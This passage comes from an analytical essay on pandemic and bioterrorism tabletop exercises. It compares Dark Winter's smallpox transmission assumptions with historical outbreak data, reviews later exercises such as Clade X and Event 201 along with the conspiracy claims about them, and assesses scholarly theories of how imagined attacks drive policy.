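The two accounts disagree about the designers' motives, but in both the rate comes from the severe end of the record. Ten was the lowest figure among the six outbreaks, which is presumably why it seemed conservative. But the designers had chosen those six from 34 because they resembled a scenario in which smallpox spreads out of control. That selection was reasonable for exploring how bad such an attack could be, but it was a poor basis for estimating the likely severity.

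Biodefence advocates were already using severe outbreaks as illustrations. Henderson (1998), in *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, wrote that two European smallpox epidemics of the 1970s had vividly shown the scale of the problem. The players in Dark Winter were given an even higher figure than the one in the model. According to a slide at the first meeting, a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, and few people were now immune. Many imported cases had infected nobody, but the slide did not include this.

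### What the outbreak records show

The most direct check on the designers' figure is *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a 2006 review by Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues. They searched nearly 6,000 titles for smallpox outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945, and found 45 outbreaks with enough information to use. Some had spread to separate regions, so the researchers split those up and analysed 51 in all. For each one, they calculated an "initial R" by dividing the number of people in the first wave of new infections by the number of original cases.

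The median was 2 and the range was 0 to 38. In about half of the outbreaks the initial R was 1 or less, and in 31 percent the original patients infected nobody. The typical outbreak had four cases and one death. The largest had 134 cases, whereas a single case followed by three waves at an R of 10 would produce a total of 1,111 cases.

Smallpox spread much faster in hospitals. Among the 30 outbreaks with detailed records, the median initial R was 12 where at least 70 percent of the later patients had caught the disease in a hospital, and 1 where no more than 30 percent had. It also spread faster when doctors didn't recognise the first case. The median was then 15 rather than 3 in hospital outbreaks, and 4 rather than 1 in the community. A rate of ten is therefore realistic for an undiagnosed patient on a hospital ward, but high for almost anyone else.

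A few months after Dark Winter, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) reached a much less alarming result than the exercise had in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*. Three of the four worked at the CDC. Their spreadsheet model moved patients day by day from incubation to fever to rash to recovery. They started with 100 infected people and an R of 3, which they called "notably higher than most historical averages", and also tried 2 and 5. R was the most important variable. Without intervention, doubling it increased the number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold.

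In their model, an outbreak with an R of 3 ended within a year, after about 4,200 cases, if officials isolated a quarter of the remaining infectious patients each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third. The model was not especially optimistic, since it assumed an unlimited supply of people who could catch the disease. But it began with 100 infected people, a thirtieth of the number in Dark Winter, and assumed that vaccination took effect immediately.

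Raymond Gani and Steve Leach of Porton Down in Britain published a higher estimate in Nature that December. They modelled how smallpox had spread in epidemics over three centuries. They put R at 4 to 6 for infections in the community of a modern industrialised country, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). They thought it might briefly reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognised the disease and hospitals took precautions. In their view, estimates of 10 to 20 came from atypical outbreaks, and those of about 2 ignored existing immunity.

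The median of 2 in Bhatnagar and colleagues' review is probably too low for an American attack, partly because smallpox spreads faster where fewer people are immune. If half the people a patient meets are immune and he infects two of the others, he would have infected four if nobody had been immune, and about three if a fifth had been. Gani and Leach assumed that roughly a fifth of people in industrialised countries were immune in 2001. Nishiura and colleagues describe a model that allowed for existing immunity and produced an R0 of 6.9. None of these best estimates reaches ten as a lasting average. Dark Winter's designers could not have read any of these studies in June 2001, but the outbreak records already existed.

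### The case for a high rate

Dark Winter's designers still had good reasons to worry. American doctors had no experience of smallpox, and its first symptoms are like those of flu, so doctors could easily have sent the first victims to ordinary wards. The script mentions a patient in Germany who never left his hospital room but infected 30 people working in or visiting the building.

A median from outbreaks that mostly began with one traveller can also understate the danger of an attack on thousands. If nine out of ten patients infect one person each and the tenth infects 31, the median is 1 but the average is four. A country that imports one case will probably avoid a patient like the tenth, but a country with 3,000 cases will have its share of them. The average is therefore the better guide to an attack, and in such a lopsided record it is likely to be higher than the median.

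The designers also argued that Americans had lost much of their protection since routine vaccination ended. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that 41 percent of the population was under 30 and so mostly unvaccinated. They said that older people's decades-old vaccinations might not prevent infection but would often prevent death. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense adds on its web page about the exercise that smallpox had never broken out in such a dense, mobile and unvaccinated population.

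But the difference from post-war Europe is smaller than it sounds. Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that most adults there had last been vaccinated as children, so their immunity had faded too. A 1999 National Academies report noted that smallpox in countries normally free of it had spread mainly to close family, even where many people were unvaccinated.

An outbreak might be easier to spot in a largely unvaccinated country, even though more people could catch smallpox. People with an old vaccination often get a mild or unusual form of the disease, which doctors tend to miss. Unvaccinated people are more likely to get the typical rash. Among the first patients in the review's detailed records, doctors recognised smallpox in all nine with typical symptoms but in only three of the thirteen with atypical ones.

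Smallpox no longer circulates, so nobody can observe how fast it would spread today. *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission*, a review of the evidence, calls the virus's speed of spread in a developed country unknown and a major source of uncertainty for planners. An R of 10 was therefore defensible as a severe case. The designers would have informed the players better by adding a second line to the chart, at an R of 3 or 5, to show how much the death toll depended on this unknown number.

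### One rate for every wave

Even if ten was right for the first wave, it was probably too high for the next two. A missed hospital case infects many people because nobody knows it is smallpox. Once doctors identify the disease, they isolate the patients and vaccinate their contacts. Health workers did both in all thirty outbreaks with detailed records, and controlled every one.

The first wave is therefore a poor guide to the rest of an outbreak. One outbreak in the review had an initial R of 11 and grew to 134 cases, but ended within three generations. Another had an initial R of 2 and lasted nine generations, but reached 28 cases. In Yugoslavia, cases grew more than tenfold twice in a row, from one to 11 and then to 140, while doctors were still failing to recognize the disease. Two more tenfold waves would have brought 1,400 cases and then 14,000. Instead, the authorities ended the epidemic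 in its fourth wave.

Doctors in Dark Winter recognised the disease much sooner. At the first meeting there were only about 50 confirmed and suspected cases, and television stations were already reporting the outbreak. Almost all of the 3,000 original victims would therefore have fallen ill after the country knew what to look for. The designers used a rate of spread typical of missed cases, even though doctors in their script identified the disease within days.

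They could reply that finding an outbreak is different from controlling it. European health workers usually had only a handful of patients. At the last meeting in Dark Winter, the briefers estimated 100 contacts for each of 16,000 patients, or 1.6 million people to trace, and called the task effectively impossible. Frightened staff were also staying away from the hospitals. R would probably have fallen more slowly than it did in Europe, but it very likely would still have fallen.

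A decline in R can greatly reduce the number of cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is 10 for the first wave, 2 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The 3,000 original victims infect 30,000 people, who infect 60,000, who infect 30,000. The total is 123,000 cases, compared with more than 3.3 million if R stays at 10, and the outbreak is shrinking by the third wave.

### Atlantic Storm

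In the Atlantic Storm exercise of January 2005, former leaders from Europe and North America played heads of government facing smallpox attacks in several countries. O'Toole and Inglesby, by then at the University of Pittsburgh, helped to organise it. This time the designers assumed that each of the first patients would infect three people, and that this number would drop to 0.25 as control measures took effect.

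An organiser named Smith said in Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* that the organisers had wanted estimates a wide range of public health officials would accept. "Frankly, it's a big enough problem as it is," he said. The CDC had criticised films and media reports in which one patient infected as many as 20 others. Dark Winter's players had seen the same figure on a slide.

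At Atlantic Storm's rates, each original patient leads to three cases in the next wave, and those three lead to about one more in all later waves combined. That makes about five cases for each original patient, including the original. At those rates, Dark Winter's 3,000 original victims would have resulted in a total of roughly 15,000 cases, slightly fewer than the 16,000 in the exercise by the players' last meeting.

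Much of what happened in Dark Winter could therefore have happened at the lower rate, and only the later projections needed an R of ten. When the players quarrelled over the Texas National Guard, there were only 2,000 cases, apparently all from the original attack, and most of the vaccine was already gone. R had hardly begun to affect the number of patients, although the players' belief that it was high may have influenced their decisions.

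The vaccine shortage also looks realistic at the lower rate. Meltzer and colleagues found that health workers in past outbreaks had used a median of 2,155 doses per case. At that ratio, 15,000 cases would take about 32 million doses, and the United States had 12 million. The comparison is rough, because officials facing a small outbreak often vaccinated far more people than they needed to. In 1947, New York vaccinated more than 6 million people after a single case. But it suggests that the country could have run short with far fewer than 3 million patients.

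Atlantic Storm's players still had to choose between vaccinating around known cases and vaccinating whole populations, and they discussed which governments would be willing or politically able to share their stocks. In Dark Winter, the script determined that foreign governments would offer small amounts or none. A government has to decide early whether to share, before it can know that R will fall to 0.25, and a slower epidemic does not remove its reasons for keeping vaccine for its own citizens.

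With a low R, the size of the crisis depends almost entirely on how many people are infected at the start. If the attackers infect 30 people instead of 3,000, Atlantic Storm's rates lead to about 150 cases, roughly the size of the larger European outbreaks. Relias Media noted that an attack on the scenario's scale might be unlikely. A cautious R made the epidemic more believable, but it could not show whether terrorists were able to obtain the virus and infect thousands of people.

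## What did Clade X and the later exercises change?

By 2005 governments around the world had stockpiled smallpox vaccine, so a smallpox attack was no longer the worst case the organisers of Dark Winter could imagine. For Clade X, which they held in a Washington hotel on 15 May 2018, they invented a disease with no vaccine. Eric Toner spent a year designing the scenario, according to Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation*.

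Ten players advised an imaginary president. Nine of them, including the former senators Tom Daschle and Jim Talent and the former CDC director Julie Gerberding, came from outside the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which ran the exercise. The tenth, the center's director, Tom Inglesby, played the national security adviser and questioned the others, according to an eyewitness account in The New Yorker, *The Terrifying Lessons of a Pandemic Simulation*.

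By the first meeting, a new respiratory disease had infected more than 400 people and killed 50, mostly in Frankfurt and Caracas. The players later learned that a group called A Brighter Dawn had engineered and released the virus to return the world's population to pre-industrial levels. The scenario ended after twenty months with 150 million people dead, about 15 million of them American.

Some of the players' behaviour was informative. Talent, playing the defence secretary, leaned towards banning flights from the affected countries because he expected Congress to punish a president who seemed passive. He was willing to follow the health experts, who opposed a ban, but he needed an argument that voters would accept. He suggested telling voters that a ban would make it harder to protect their own health, an argument none of the experts had thought of. Five months into the scenario, Daschle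 complained that he still couldn't tell who was in charge.

The designers had settled other results in advance. Nature's *Two decades of pandemic war games failed to account for Donald Trump* (2020) presents the failure of travel bans to stop the virus as an early lesson of Clade X. But the designers had decided that half of those infected would have few or no symptoms, so infected travellers were bound to get through. They also controlled when the vaccine would arrive. In *Clade X Discussion Panel*, Hurt reports that the vaccine was still six to nine months away six months into the outbreak. If it had arrived on time, people would have had it at least five months before the scenario ended.

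### The 900 million

Toner told Business Insider that a disease like the one in Clade X could kill 900 million people if efforts to make a vaccine kept failing. Of the about thirty headlines that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists on its Clade X page, five give 900 million or a billion deaths, and only one gives 150 million, the exercise's own death toll. The Toronto Sun's headline, "Next pandemic could kill a billion people: researchers", turns a conditional statement about an invented virus into a forecast about the next real pandemic.

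The higher figure is also close to the most people such a virus could kill. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, and the virus killed roughly a tenth of those it infected, so about 760 million would have died if everyone had caught it. To kill 900 million, it would have to infect everyone and kill about 12 percent. The death rate might well rise that far once hospitals collapsed, as they did in the story, but nearly everyone would still have to be infected.

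### Which recommendations needed an engineered virus?

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security presented six recommendations on the day of the exercise. Its *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) lists them and adds that staff would spend the following weeks drawing out the main points of the players' unscripted discussion. The recommendations were therefore presumably ready, or nearly so, before the players spoke. The table pairs each one with the part of the story that best supports it.

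| Recommendation | Support in the scenario | Needs an engineered virus? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop vaccines and drugs for new diseases within months | No vaccine after twenty months | No |
| Build a strong global health security system | The disease spread worldwide from Germany and Venezuela | No |
| Build a robust national public health system | A student brought the disease home to an American college | No |
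| Plan how to use all the country's healthcare in a catastrophe | Private hospitals turned patients away | No |
| Adopt an international strategy on research that increases pandemic risks | Scientists in the group engineered the virus | Yes, though an accident would do |
| Prepare the national security agencies for infectious disease emergencies | Troops fell ill, and the group claimed responsibility | Partly |

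Only the recommendation about research depends on the virus coming from a laboratory, and it would apply without terrorists. Rules on research might not have stopped A Brighter Dawn, since a group planning mass murder would ignore them, although they could make dangerous knowledge and materials harder to get. Security agencies would need to prepare for a natural pandemic too, because it would also infect soldiers and weaken allied governments. But they would need an attack scenario to practise finding the culprits.

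Toner largely agreed, telling Business Insider that the response would not necessarily differ for a natural virus and that a virus like Clade X could just as easily emerge by itself. The attackers were useful mainly because they made the pandemic a matter for security officials. In Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, Toner calls the Center's exercises "primarily educational tools" and says one aim is to show leaders that a pandemic can disrupt a country as much as a national security event.

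In January 2019 six members of a commission on health security, three of them serving in Congress, played a shorter version of Clade X with two senior health officials. Much of the discussion afterwards was about renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act and funding preparedness for several years at a time, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019). Organisers thus used a story about an engineered virus to support a law that also covers natural outbreaks. The discussion is weak evidence that the exercise persuaded anyone, since the commission's purpose was already to strengthen health security, and one player, Representative Susan Brooks, had also taken part in the original.

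### A disease without a record

Dark Winter's R of ten can be compared with dozens of real smallpox outbreaks, but the Clade X virus was fictional and has no outbreak record to check. Toner said it was about as contagious and as deadly as SARS, which infected more than 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed about a tenth of them. But SARS patients were not very contagious until they were seriously ill, so the disease spread mostly in hospitals and clinics. People with the Clade X virus could pass it on for up to a week before they had symptoms.

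The designers had in effect kept the death rate of SARS and removed one of the main things that had helped to stop it. Each assumption is believable alone. COVID-19 later spread widely from people without symptoms, though it killed a much smaller share of those it infected. The likelihood of the two occurring together is a matter of judgement, and Toner would not fully explain how the team had concluded that somebody could make such a virus. "We don't want to provide a recipe for how to do this," he said. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders must take an important part of the scenario on trust.

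Replacing smallpox was sensible in one way, since there is little point in rehearsing a vaccine shortage that governments have already fixed. But it left the exercises with no obvious stopping point, because designers can always invent another disease that no existing vaccine prevents.

### Smaller enemies and larger audiences

In Dark Winter suspicion fell on a state, Iraq, but A Brighter Dawn, the fictional group in Clade X, had its own scientists. The designers modelled the group on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That precedent is awkward because Aum's biological weapons never caused mass casualties, so the scenario is plausible only if advances in biology since the 1990s have made the work much easier. Business Insider says they have, and Toner's team was convinced of it, but the players accepted it as a premise.

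The threat of retaliation may deter a state, but it is unlikely to deter a small group that wants to kill most of humanity. Governments that fear such groups rather than states therefore have more reason to watch laboratories and their suppliers.

Most people who heard of Dark Winter learned about it from hearings and news reports, whereas Clade X was streamed live on Facebook, with mock news bulletins made to look real. Streaming let the organisers reach the public directly, but they could not control what viewers did with the footage.

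### Event 201, monkeypox and Catastrophic Contagion

The next exercise had no attackers. On 18 October 2019 the Center, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held a three-and-a-half-hour pandemic exercise in New York. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists fifteen players, including a Lufthansa crisis manager, a Marriott executive and George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. In the scenario, a natural coronavirus killed 65 million people in eighteen months, according to Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*. Toner told the magazine that the model behind that number was "relatively crude" and meant only to start a discussion. Event 201 shows that organisers could build an alarming scenario and attract senior people to it without including a terrorist.

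Terrorists returned to the scenarios in March 2021, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Munich Security Conference ran an online exercise for nineteen leaders and experts. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes a monkeypox outbreak in the fictional country of Brinia that begins with 1,421 known cases and four deaths. Much later, the players learn that terrorists had infiltrated a civilian laboratory with weak oversight. By the end of the exercise, there are 3.2 billion cases and 271 million deaths.

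After the exercise, NTI's staff wrote five recommendations. They state that the participants did not help write these and were not asked to endorse them. The recommendations include all three projects that the report's foreword lists as ones NTI was already pursuing, among them a new international body to reduce the risks of biological research and a new way of investigating outbreaks of unknown origin, so the exercise probably did more to illustrate NTI's proposals than to generate them.

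Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for Clade X, Event 201 and the monkeypox exercise. A funder worried about catastrophic pandemics would naturally support all three, so they aren't three independent signs that experts expect such a pandemic.

In October 2022 the Center, the World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation ran Catastrophic Contagion in Brussels. The players were ten current and former health ministers and senior officials, mostly from Africa and Asia, together with Bill Gates. They dealt with a disease deadlier than COVID-19 that mainly affected children and young people. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Catastrophic Contagion* says the players disagreed about school closures and travel restrictions. In 2018 The New Yorker had described scientific opinion on travel bans as established. The players' disagreement suggests that the question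 was less settled than Clade X had made it look.

### The claim that organisers planned the outbreaks

Three months after Event 201, a new coronavirus was spreading in China, and people asked the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security whether it had predicted the outbreak. The Center replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the organisers had explicitly said the scenario was not a prediction. It added that its assumptions about the fictional virus did not resemble the real one, and that it was not forecasting 65 million deaths. Others claimed that the exercise had been used to plan the pandemic. This claim has returned repeatedly since March 2020, and PolitiFact has rejected several versions of it. The organisers had announced the event beforehand and invited the public to watch, which people hiding a plot would be unlikely to do.

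The monkeypox exercise matched later events even more closely. Its imaginary attack was set on 15 May 2022, and several countries detected real cases of monkeypox that month. The New York Post called the resemblance "eerily" close, and posts claiming that somebody had planned or engineered the outbreak spread alongside the article, according to Logically Facts.

NTI replied that the timing was "purely a coincidence". It had chosen monkeypox from options its advisers offered, partly because the disease differed from COVID-19. Health authorities had been warning about it for years, and Nigeria had had an outbreak since 2017. The real strain had historically killed up to 1 percent of patients, while the fictional one killed about 8.5 percent.

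Coincidences like this are less surprising than they look. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that organisations hold twenty exercises and each has a 1 in 20 chance of resembling a real outbreak soon afterwards. The chance that at least one will is about 64 percent. Designers also pick diseases that specialists already worry about, often because those diseases have broken out before, as the coronavirus SARS had. People then share the exercise that matched and forget the others.

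No matching outbreak followed Catastrophic Contagion. According to Science Feedback, a YouTube video in December 2022 claimed that the exercise meant Gates and the WHO had "announced" when the next pandemic would come. Others said it was preparation for a pandemic planned for 2025, but none occurred that year.

The Center's pages for Clade X, Event 201 and Catastrophic Contagion now open with the same notice as its Dark Winter page, saying that the scenario and the modelling inputs were fictional. The notice also calls each exercise a training resource for officials, though the Center meant Clade X for the general public as well. The organisers want viewers to believe that something like the scenario could happen, but not to expect that particular outbreak. Viewers can do both, but a realistic news bulletin about a fictional epidemic does much more to persuade them that something like it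 could happen than to stop them expecting that one.

The scholars who criticise these exercises argue that they shape what people believe and what governments do, not that the organisers caused the outbreaks. Their claim could be true even if no outbreak ever followed, so showing that Event 201 had nothing to do with the origin of COVID-19 doesn't answer it. The organisers accept part of the claim. NTI states that it designed the monkeypox exercise to raise awareness among experts and leaders, and would presumably add that the danger deserves their attention. The scholars and the organisers disagree about whether an exercise gives leaders an accurate idea of that danger.

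The conspiracy videos are also some evidence about what people believed. They show that part of the audience concluded that the people running the exercises were the threat, which the organisers never intended. One of the published lessons of Catastrophic Contagion was that countries should prepare laws and procedures to combat misinformation in the next pandemic. That advice probably did not reassure people who already suspected a plot.

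## How do imagined attacks lead to action before any attack occurs?

In May 2005, Montreal's airport closed after white powder was found there. People in decontamination suits arrived, police controlled the crowds, and the closure disrupted flights from other cities. A day later, the authorities identified the powder as flour. The suspicion of an attack had caused much of the disruption that a small attack would have.

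An attack that hasn't happened can't cause anything, so people who act in advance must be responding to what they believe or feel about it, or to a rule someone else made. Several scholars have tried to explain how this works, mostly in theories about the war on terror. These theories are also relevant to biological exercises, which ask people to respond to something that hasn't happened.

### Can an alarm turn out to be wrong?

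In *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact*, the philosopher Brian Massumi uses the Montreal incident to argue that a threat can justify action whether or not it ever arrives. A threat concerns the future, so nothing in the present can disprove it. The fear it causes is real now, as is the disruption that follows, so officials can treat the fear as a reason to act. Massumi concludes that the officials "have always already been right", because they were right to worry if the attack comes and can say they had everything under control if it doesn't. He calls such a threat, which people feel to be certain, an "affective fact".

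The flour incident doesn't support Massumi's argument very well. The powder wasn't toxic, and people knew it within a day. Closing the airport may still have been right, but we don't need a special theory of feeling to explain why. A one-day closure is a fairly modest precaution against possible anthrax, especially less than four years after the anthrax letters. Massumi also says that nobody was annoyed because the response had restored their confidence, but he doesn't cite any passengers.

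His example of Iraq is stronger. He argues that the Bush government, by repeating the charge that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, made it a fact for most Americans before the invasion and for at least the first year of the war. Pollsters can check what people believed. But the belief may have weakened later, after inspectors failed to find the weapons. If it did, events can refute a felt threat, though in this case they did so too late to prevent the war.

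Massumi doesn't measure anyone's fear. His evidence about the government includes several of President Bush's garbled sentences and a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that Bush never met with his war cabinet to discuss whether to invade Iraq. Woodward's report is useful evidence of how Bush made the decision, but it doesn't show that fear led to it. Cheney's one percent doctrine is closer to what Massumi describes, because under it officials were to act without waiting for the analysis.

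In his later book *Ontopower*, Massumi calls pre-emption the operative logic of our time and argues that threats are now "felt into reality" whether or not there is credible intelligence of them. A reviewer of the book in *Society and Space* remarks that the power he describes is so extensive that it might approach Spinoza's idea of God. A theory that broad is hard to test because almost any decision could be an example of it.

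### Showing disasters in advance

Richard Grusin, a media theorist, thinks that imagining disasters makes real ones less shocking. He coined the term "premediation" for the way media show possible disasters before they happen. September 11 took Americans by surprise, and many watched it live. Afterwards, in his account, the media presented so many possible catastrophes that the next one could not come as a complete surprise. None of these forecasts had to be correct. A review in the arts journal Leonardo quotes him as saying that premediation serves to "maintain a low level of fear in the present" and to prevent another shock like September 11. Grusin (2010) writes in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book on the subject, that the practice was older than September 11 but intensified after it.

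The mock news bulletins in Clade X fit this description well, but Grusin and Massumi expect different effects from them. Massumi thinks an alarm produces fear that is itself disruptive, whereas Grusin expects a steady supply of imagined disasters to keep people mildly afraid and so protect them from something worse. Both effects could occur, perhaps in different people. Researchers could test this by questioning viewers before and after a bulletin, and again when a real outbreak begins.

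The anthrax letters of 2001 are a rough test of Grusin's theory. Novels and congressional hearings had already described possible germ attacks, yet the letters still badly frightened Americans. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since few people had heard of Dark Winter by then and Grusin dates the main growth of premediation to the following years.

In the blog post *Premediating Sandy* (2012), Grusin applied premediation to Hurricane Sandy, which the media had called a "Frankenstorm" for days before it reached land. This stretches the term a long way, because meteorologists were tracking an actual storm and their forecasts gave people time to get out of its way. If premediation covers both a weather forecast and an invented smallpox attack, we can't tell from the label alone whether an audience has good reason to be afraid.

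### Imagination as official work

After September 11, officials also came to see imagination as part of their job. The commission that investigated the attacks found that the security services had not used enough imagination, a finding that Marieke de Goede, Stephanie Simon and Marijn Hoijtink discuss in *Performing preemption* (2014). De Goede had already borrowed Grusin's term "premediation" in *Beyond risk* (2008). She argues that premediation had become a security practice that uses the language of risk but also goes beyond it, and that it feeds both anxiety and desire.

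Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, two scholars of international relations, say that imagination is "constitutive of security knowledge", meaning that when officials can't know what will happen, they count what they can imagine as part of their knowledge. Stockdale (2016), in *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*, quotes this and concludes that officials who act on an imagined future must largely construct their own evidence. People suspected of a future act also can't prove that they won't commit it.

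Stockdale's main Canadian example is a man arrested at Toronto's airport in 2011. Police alleged that he was on his way to train with the militant group al-Shabaab, though they said he had posed no direct threat to Canadians. But a court convicted him, and, as Stockdale concedes, the law has long allowed police to arrest people who are preparing a serious crime. American no-fly lists are a better example. In a 2015 court case, officials described decisions to put people on the lists as predictive judgements, and a former CIA analyst testified that there was no sign the government had checked their accuracy. His testimony supports Stockdale's worry about officials who rely on conjecture, but it also implies that such predictions can be checked.

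British law requires the emergency services and many other organisations to hold regular exercises. In *The myth of preparedness*, Aradau describes one series, Project Argus, in which business managers watch a film of a bomb going off in a place like their own and decide what to do. The police advisers open by saying the next attack is "a question of when, not if". The guide to another exercise specifies a Wednesday afternoon, a temperature of 7°C and a light breeze. Aradau says the stories in these exercises have to be credible but do not have to be true.

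She also thinks that the exercises involve too little imagination. Argus gives players set tasks for the first 5, 15 and 40 minutes but doesn't cover the causes of the attack. According to a summary by the Danish research institute DIIS, she and van Munster later argued that such exercises reduce the future to managing exits, access and surveillance. This is a fair description, but a shop manager with a few minutes to clear a building can do nothing about the causes of terrorism. The criticism applies better to a government, which has time to consider both the causes and the immediate response.

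Planners don't have to take every imaginable attack seriously. In the RAND paper *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) suggest first asking whether a new threat is only a variant of one that existing defences already cover. They would then rank the remaining threats by how easy they are to carry out. By that standard, an attack that needs a rare virus and a skilled laboratory would rank low. Officials may not follow this advice, but de Goede and her colleagues report in *Performing preemption* that pre-emption meets obstacles and reversals in practice, so an imagined threat does not automatically lead to action.

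### Paying for defences against unknown diseases

In *Pre-empting Emergence*, the social theorist Melinda Cooper (2006) explains why a government might pay for work on diseases that do not exist yet. By the 1990s, many microbiologists had given up hope of a final victory over infectious disease. They were confident that new diseases would emerge but could not say which, where or when. American strategists came to think about terrorism in much the same way, and the National Security Strategy of 2002 promised action against threats "before they are fully formed". On this reasoning, defensive research can't wait for the next threat to appear, because nobody can know what it will be.

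Cooper argues that this suited an industry in trouble. Investors had poured money into biotechnology in the late 1990s, but most of the companies had no product to sell when the boom ended in 2000. By her account, the industry's fortunes had reached an all-time low in 2003 when the government rescued it with ten years of biodefence funding. In 2004 Congress passed Project BioShield, which authorised $5.6 billion for vaccines and drugs against biological attack.

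Her endnotes give her theory mixed support. According to one, Bush first announced BioShield in 2002, before the low point, but it was stuck in Congress for more than a year and the companies it was supposed to attract were unenthusiastic. Companies in need of rescue would presumably have been keener. Their reluctance fits Nunn's simpler point that drug companies will not prepare for an unlikely attack unless somebody pays them to. Another endnote supports her theory better, citing an account that struggling genomics firms lobbied the Clinton government for biodefence work in the late 1990s.

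Industry lobbying could therefore explain part of the spending, and contracts and lobbying records could show how much. Cooper's larger claim, that the war on terror was as much a response to the economic downturn as to September 11, is much harder to believe because the United States has had many downturns without starting such a war.

### An attack that people name, stage and play

Ben Anderson looks more closely at what happens in a single exercise, which RAND ran, about a nuclear explosion at the port of Long Beach, California. According to RAND testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the Department of Homeland Security supported the work in 2004, and the participants included senior officials and the owners of critical infrastructure. Meade and Molander (2006), in *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack*, describe the aim as exploring how the damage could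 spread through the economy and society.

Anderson (2010), in *Security and the Future*, finds three "quasi-causal" operations in the exercise. The term seems apt because the explosion influences people as a cause would, although it never happens. First, the organisers name a type of event that could happen, which makes the future look threatening. They then stage the event in phases: it happens, it grows into a crisis, and people respond and recover. Finally, the participants play out the consequences, which makes the future feel present to them, although much of it remains unknowable.

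All three operations occurred in Dark Winter. Its designers turned a general worry about bioterrorism into an imagined smallpox attack and staged it as three meetings. The players experienced the attack as a series of decisions they had to make. In his other 2010 article, Anderson follows Lakoff in saying that the players later described to Congress their surprise and horror at the lack of preparedness.

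However, the exercise left out one part of Anderson's sequence, because it stopped before the recovery. This might have made the players more anxious to act than if they had seen the epidemic end. Organisers could test this by running the same outbreak with and without a recovery phase and asking the players afterwards how urgent the problem seemed.

Without such comparisons, Anderson's scheme describes exercises better than it explains their effects. A school fire drill also has a named danger, set phases and people acting out the response, but it rarely leads anyone to take the issue to Congress. Anderson accepts that vividly imagining a future need not cause action, and mentions the debate about whether apocalyptic pictures of climate change leave people apathetic.

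### Plausible rockets and bored players

In *Practicing Uncertainty*, the anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash tested some of these ideas against what people actually do. She spent fifteen months observing preparations for Turning Point, an annual Israeli emergency exercise that involves every ministry and asks the whole population to take part. Most of its scenarios are about war, but the 2012 exercise simulated an earthquake and tsunami.

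The writers told her repeatedly that they did not want a worst case. An official whom she calls Eyal Barak said that the scenario should be serious but plausible, and criticised Dark Winter's designers, who he said "just chose the extreme". For the 2015 exercise he kept a large table of rocket strikes, damaged buildings and injuries so that nobody could add casualties at will. Israel's intelligence agencies also assess the probabilities of various threats before the writers begin. The writers therefore start from something closer to a risk assessment than Dark Winter's designers did, though they don't treat the scenario as a forecast.

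The exercise was uncertain even for its organisers. They wrote 24,000 incidents in advance for 2015, but could not script how people would respond. When two towns evacuated their residents on the second day, the organisers had to aim the next day's simulated rockets at other cities. A hospital director in the north rang to ask them to send no more imaginary casualties. Players ignored most of the blackouts and mistook other problems for cyberattacks. Samimian-Darash argues that the exercise prepares people for uncertainty by producing more of it, and that the organisers then look for the problems this reveals. Her account counts against Aradau's picture of players as automatons, at least in Israel.

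The writers also used plausibility to persuade people. When one worried that participants would find the story unrealistic, another asked which events they should add to make it realistic. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiment showed that extra events can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Writers who prefer plausible events can still produce a large scenario. Hezbollah fired about 100 rockets a day at Israel in 2006, but in the exercise Barak spoke of two or three thousand a day. The higher figure might be an exaggeration, or it might reflect a better-armed Hezbollah.

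Despite what the writers told her, Samimian-Darash concludes that years of exercises have produced a "real reality of emergency". She cites growing threats, rising numbers of participants and new emergency departments in more ministries. But Israel also fought three campaigns in Gaza between 2008 and 2014, and those campaigns could explain much of this without the exercises.

She did not measure fear either, but she watched staff in the transport ministry's situation room as reports of rockets and an ammonia leak came in. She felt the pressure herself but noted that the staff seemed too busy to be apprehensive. If that is typical, players may act because they have a task to do rather than because they are afraid.

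Anderson has since studied people who are not moved at all by imagined disasters. A talk summarised on Mid Sweden University's *Ben Anderson* page describes a live pandemic exercise in which something like boredom spread among the participants. He argues that such indifference was a problem from the start, and that people invented scenarios and exercises partly to overcome it. Alexander Langmuir had faced a similar problem when he failed to interest the public in germ warfare.

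Boredom is a problem for any theory in which imagined attacks work by frightening people, but bored people can still act. A British hospital, for example, is legally required to hold its exercises whether or not the staff find them frightening. The imagined attack may have influenced the politicians who passed the law, and after that the duty can continue even if the exercises frighten no one.

### Claims that evidence could settle

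Several of these claims are about cause and effect, so evidence could count against them. The table gives one possible result for each.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Imagined threats lead to action by making people afraid (Massumi) | Support for action rises just as much among people who feel no fear |
| Showing disasters in advance softens the shock of a real one (Grusin) | People who had seen the most imagined disasters are as shocked as everyone else |
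| Officials let imagination stand in for evidence (Stockdale, Aradau and van Munster) | Records show that officials regularly reject vivid scenarios because the evidence is poor |
| Biodefence money was partly a rescue for biotechnology (Cooper) | Most of it went to firms that were not in trouble, and few firms had lobbied for it |
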